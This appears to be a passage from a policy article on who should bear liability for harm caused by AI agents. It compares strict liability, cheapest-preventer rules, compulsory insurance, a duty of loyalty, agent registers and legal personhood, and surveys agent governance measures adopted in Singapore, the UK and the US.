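Under strict liability, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The guesthouse owner would only have to show that the family's agent posted the review and that the review cost her $3,000. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of American finance, wants any company that deploys an agent to be responsible for everything the agent does.

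The best argument for strict liability is that an injured person can't see how the agent worked, so she would struggle to prove that anyone was careless. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to consider whether a task needs an agent. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays for none of the remaining accidents, however many tasks it gives to agents.

Better Markets expects courts to arrive at something close to strict liability anyway. It cites Moffatt's case against Air Canada and a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, in which patients' families say the company denied care using a model it knew had a 90% error rate. A court let that lawsuit proceed and ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the algorithm. But the tribunal found Air Canada negligent, and the families accuse UnitedHealth of wrongdoing, so neither case shows that courts would hold a careful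 company liable.

The main objection is that deployers differ widely. A bank can test an agent and set its fees to cover the agent's mistakes. A family that installed a free app can do neither, but would still owe $3,000. Legislators could limit the rule to businesses, but then the guesthouse owner would have no such claim against the family.

When several companies are involved, Better Markets points to joint liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any of them. That company must then try to recover the others' shares. This gives each company a reason to watch its partners. But victims will tend to sue the richest company, which may have contributed little to the harm and may be unable to recover anything from a bankrupt partner.

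### Liability for the cheapest preventer

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example by asking which party could prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents in 1970 and called that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose an agent gets the date wrong in 1% of flight bookings, and each mistake costs $500. Without precautions, the average loss is $5 per booking. The family, the airline and the provider could each do something about it, at these invented costs:

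| Who bears the loss | Precaution | Cost per booking | Share of mistakes prevented | Remaining loss per booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family | Checking every booking themselves | $4.00 | 90% | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| The airline | Holding the seats until the customer confirms | $2.00 | 80% | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| The provider | A program that compares the dates with the request | $0.50 | 80% | $1.00 | $1.50 |

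If the family bears the loss, it will spend $4.00 per booking on checking to save $4.50. The provider won't add its program because doing so would save it nothing. If the provider bears the loss, it will spend 50 cents on the program to save $4.00, and the family will no longer have to check. Over a million bookings, moving the loss from families to the provider saves $3 million. Families are better off even if the provider adds its full cost of $1.50 per booking to the price.

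In theory, a contract could achieve the same result. The provider could offer to cover wrong dates for $2 a booking, and families would gain by accepting. But they would have to know how often the agent gets dates wrong, and usually only the provider has measured this.

The rule can backfire if a court or legislature chooses the wrong party. Suppose the airline is now the cheapest preventer because most of the mistakes come from its confusing date display, and the provider's program would catch only 8% of them. The program would save 40 cents for every 50 cents spent, so a liable provider would leave it out and pay for all the mistakes. The total would be $5.00 per booking, which is worse than leaving the loss with the family.

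A court would rarely have figures like those in the table, because obtaining them takes experiments. Even attempts to identify which agent made a mistake are unreliable. The party that could have prevented the mistake most cheaply may also not be the one whose agent made it. Some precautions, such as a common date format, work only if two companies adopt them together, so neither company alone is the cheapest preventer.

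Wagman cites the payment card industry's switch to chips as a precedent. The card networks assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted chip technology, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. The rule worked well because the industry already knew the right precaution, and anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader.

A similar rule for agents could apply to specific checks. Google's payment protocol, for example, allows payment companies to reject duplicate purchases but doesn't require it. Card networks or legislators could make a company that skips this check pay for the duplicates. But a rule like this only works for mistakes that a known check can catch. It wouldn't cover an agent that books a hotel too far from the beach, because there is no standard check for that.

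### Compulsory insurance

A victim with a strong claim may still get nothing if the person liable can't pay. Legislators could require people to insure any agent they run, as most countries do with cars, or require providers to insure every agent they sell. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for certain robots, with a fund for victims of uninsured ones, but its resolution was not binding.

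Insurance could also make agents safer. An insurer could charge less to cover an agent that needs approval for irreversible actions, giving its deployer a reason to keep that requirement. However, insurance doesn't replace a liability rule. As Wagman says, insurers can price a risk once it is clear who bears it.

The main difficulty with compulsory insurance for AI agents is pricing it. Car insurers have decades of accident records, and one driver's crash rarely makes another's more likely. Agents have a short record, which may become irrelevant when the provider updates the model. Copies of an agent can also fail at the same time, so insurers would probably cap payouts or refuse to cover some agents. If no insurer would cover an agent, compulsory insurance would effectively ban it.

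### A duty of loyalty

Liability and insurance help only people who know they have lost something. A shopper may never learn that her agent chose a hotel because the hotel paid the agent's provider. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change. A provider that earns money from merchants through fees, advertising or paid placement has a conflict of interest that its users can't see.

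Wagman wants a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, with enforceable standards for whose interests they serve and how providers disclose paid influence. Financial regulators have long imposed similar duties on brokers and advisers. The DRCF regulators warn that undisclosed partnerships may shape what agents do, and they say disclosure might help consumers.

Such a duty could make an undisclosed payment a breach even if no user can prove a loss. A regulator could look for payments in the provider's contracts and accounts without reconstructing any negotiation. It could also give the agent the same 1,000 hotel requests with and without the payment deal. If the paying hotel came first 300 times with the deal and 200 times without it, the deal would have changed the top result in about a tenth of cases.

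Disclosure alone would probably achieve much less. People use agents to avoid studying the options, and a note that a hotel pays the provider doesn't tell them whether they would have got a better offer without the deal. A loyal agent can also perform badly. In Project Deal, nothing suggests that the weaker model was disloyal when it sold the folding bike for $38. A duty to the user also doesn't protect outsiders such as the guesthouse owner.

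### A register with a named responsible party

The guesthouse owner may not know whose agent wrote the review. A public register could work like car number plates. Each agent would carry an identifier, and the register would link that identifier to a person or company that has agreed to answer for the agent. Websites could then refuse unregistered agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends something similar inside organisations. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity that others can verify, link that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and track all their agents in one central system. A public register would make these links available to outsiders. It would also make the other proposals easier to enforce, because victims need to identify a deployer or insurer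 before they can claim from it.

The main objection to registration is that people who intend to cheat won't register, or will register under someone else's name. A website may also fail to notice that an unregistered visitor is an agent. A register that anyone could search would reduce the privacy of honest users, but it could instead be designed to reveal a name only when someone has a plausible claim.

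The named party could also become a "moral crumple zone," someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A company might register a junior employee who can't stop the agent or pay for the damage it causes. To be useful, a register would have to require a responsible party with the authority to shut the agent down and enough money or insurance to cover the damage.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take on moral responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Legal responsibility is easier to take on by promise. For example, someone who guarantees a friend's loan can owe the bank money he neither borrowed nor spent.

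### Legal personhood with assets

Legislators could instead let an agent own money, make contracts and be sued, as companies can. The victim could then claim from the agent's funds without having to find anyone behind it. This would be most useful for an agent that operates for years and earns its own income, especially if nobody can trace its owner.

However, legal personhood could protect the people behind the agent more than its victims. Suppose the family's agent were a legal person with $500 in its account. The guesthouse owner could recover at most $500 of her $3,000 from it, and the family and the provider could both argue that the debt wasn't theirs. Air Canada lost with a similar argument, but the law could support it if agents were legal persons. Legislators could require agents to hold more money, but compulsory insurance could provide that security without letting the agent's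 owner avoid liability.

The comparison with companies also has limits. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that philosophers often regard companies as moral agents, able to take moral reasons into account, but usually don't regard machines that way. Legal personhood doesn't require this ability, but losing money, like any other penalty imposed on an AI agent, would not by itself deter the agent.

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from the idea of legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament asked the European Commission in a 2017 resolution to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but stated in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality. In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against granting it.

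### What governments have adopted

Wagman doubts that companies will agree on who bears losses, because each would prefer that someone else bear them. She thinks private standards work better for identity and payments, where everyone gains if systems are compatible. Governments have begun to address agents specifically, but most of what they have published is voluntary.

| Measure | Date | What it does | Is it binding? |
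|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | January 2026, revised in May | Advises organisations on limits, oversight, testing and responsibility | No, but existing law still applies |
| The British regulators' joint paper | March 2026 | Explores how existing rules apply to agents | No, but the rules it describes are |
| The US AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Collects evidence for standards on security and identity | No |
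| Idaho's and Utah's personhood laws | 2022 and 2024 | Rule out legal personhood for AI | Yes, within each state |

Singapore's framework is the most detailed of these. IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under it, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and users should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have. To keep human approval from becoming a formality, IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

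One of the framework's examples is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. Dayos does not let the agent work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

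Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. IMDA advises organisations to set out their suppliers' obligations in contracts, and to reconsider using an agent if gaps remain. This helps companies that have contracts with each other, but it doesn't give anyone outside those contracts a new legal claim.

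The DRCF's paper describes binding laws that already apply to agents, though the DRCF states that the paper itself is not policy. British data-protection rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. Financial firms that use agents must still meet the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. The regulators acknowledge that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents interact, and suggest that mapping these systems could help.

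American work on agents is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are generally voluntary, launched its agent standards initiative on 17 February and asked for comments on agent security, identity and authorisation, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says NIST also invited finance, health care and education organisations to listening sessions that would inform future standards and possibly guidance.

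Better Markets criticises American banking regulators for leaving agents out of their guidance on the risks of using models. The regulators revised the guidance in April for the first time in 15 years, but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised a separate request for information. Banks therefore had no specific federal guidance on managing the risks of their own agents, even as they wrote terms that made customers responsible for the agents they used.
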